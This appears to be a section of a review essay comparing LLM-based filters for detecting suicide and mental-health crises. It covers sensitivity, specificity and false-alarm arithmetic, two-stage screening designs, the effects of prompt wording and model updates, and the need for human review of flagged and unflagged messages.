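A filter designed for mental-health crises can outperform a general moderation tool, but how much better it does depends heavily on the test. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, evaluated a filter made by Verily, the health company that employs most of them. On 1,800 simulated messages, half of them about crises, Verily's filter had a sensitivity of 0.990 and a specificity of 0.992, compared with 0.419 and 0.999 for OpenAI's moderation tool.

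Much of that gap arises because the crises included neglect and psychosis, which OpenAI's tool isn't designed to detect. For suicide alone, Verily's filter still had clearly higher sensitivity, at 0.944 compared with 0.675 for OpenAI's tool.

The specificity is harder to trust. The messages without a crisis were about appointments, insurance, test results and other routine health matters, which are easy to tell apart from "I want to kill myself." They didn't test whether the filter would flag someone who was merely sad. Nelson and colleagues also tried both tools on 794 messages from a safety dataset made by the chip company NVIDIA, after two clinicians had checked the labels. The table applies the results to 100,000 messages with 500 true crises:

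| Tool and test set | Caught (of 500) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verily, its own messages | 495 | 800 | 38% |
| Verily, NVIDIA's messages | 491 | 14,000 | 3.4% |
| OpenAI, Verily's messages | 210 | 100 | 68% |
| OpenAI, NVIDIA's messages | 441 | 10,000 | 4.2% |

Verily's filter caught almost as many crises on the second set, but its false alarms rose more than seventeenfold. Its d′ there was 3.2, compared with 2.5 for OpenAI's tool, so it separated the two groups better and wasn't just flagging more readily. Even so, Nelson and colleagues conclude that false alarms rule out fully automatic use and that people should review the alerts.

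The filter is itself an LLM that relies on what Nelson and colleagues call "advanced prompt engineering", so it isn't really an alternative to prompting either. Its results suggest that a carefully developed prompt can work well, but the paper doesn't isolate which parts of the prompt helped.

### Broad first, strict second

Another option is to flag messages broadly and then check the flagged ones more strictly. This helps only if the second check adds information. If the same model does both checks and the prompt wording only moves its threshold, running the hypersensitive prompt and then the conservative one flags the same messages as running the conservative prompt alone.

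A second check that makes independent errors is much more useful. If it had the conservative prompt's error rates, the two steps together would catch 323 suicidal messages with about 2,050 false alarms, compared with 346 and 6,600 for the conservative prompt alone. Real checks are never fully independent, but using a different model, the rest of the conversation or a human reader could provide some of this benefit.

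*Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* tests a system in which a small classifier trained on Reddit posts first settles the short posts it is confident about, roughly two-thirds of the total. Three differently prompted LLMs then vote on the rest. On Reddit, this raised the share of suicidal posts caught from 96.7% to 98.7%, with almost no change in F1. On artificial posts that only hinted at suicide, the share rose from 88.5% to 99.9%, but this set contained no non-suicidal posts, so a system that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

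### What wording can still do

Many commercial models don't provide their probabilities. An operator could estimate them by asking the same question many times, but Wienholt and colleagues consider this impractical for most uses. A few repetitions can still give the operator a rough way to adjust how readily the model flags conversations. In the September part of the Ash audit, the LLM judge flagged 576 conversations at least once in four readings. Requiring three flags would have cut that to 258, and none of the 318 conversations removed was one in which Ash had failed to offer help. However, repetition multiplies the cost of running the model and works only if its answers vary between runs.

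Several prompts of increasing strictness can serve the same purpose. An operator could send messages flagged by the conservative prompt to a human reader and show a helpline link for those flagged only by the hypersensitive prompt. In the 100,000-message example, readers would get about 7,000 messages, and the link would appear for about 24,000 others, including 121 from people who were suicidal. The prompt is also the natural place to define what counts as suicidal thinking, which a cut-off can't do.

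A model update can undo whichever control an operator uses. With a prompt described as balanced, GPT-4o-mini caught 94% of the artificial posts in the two-stage study, while the newer GPT-5 caught only 52%. Under that prompt, any mention of coping, support or seeking help counted towards "not suicidal", and GPT-5 may have applied this rule more literally. Replies can also change between releases. *Beyond Simulations* found harmful replies to the same suicide and self-harm prompts in 12% of cases for GPT-5, 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2. Neither result measures how an update changes screening against clinicians' labels, but both are good reasons to check this after an update.

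The number of flags can alert an operator to new false alarms, but it is a poor guide to new misses. Since about 95% of the conservative prompt's flags are false alarms, a jump in flags after a model update almost certainly means more false alarms. But if sensitivity fell from 69% to 50%, the number of flags would drop by only 1.4%, which an operator could easily mistake for normal variation. To find new misses, the operator has to run the old and new models on the same clinician-labelled messages before switching.

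A steady flag count can also hide a long-standing problem. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) examined an LLM that labelled UK police incident logs, a different task from suicide screening. The model was oversensitive, and the researchers argue that a user could not have known this without structured human review of many cases. Only one person reviewed the cases, but the most important errors were not borderline. An operator should therefore have people regularly read a random sample of flagged and unflagged messages, even when the model hasn't changed.
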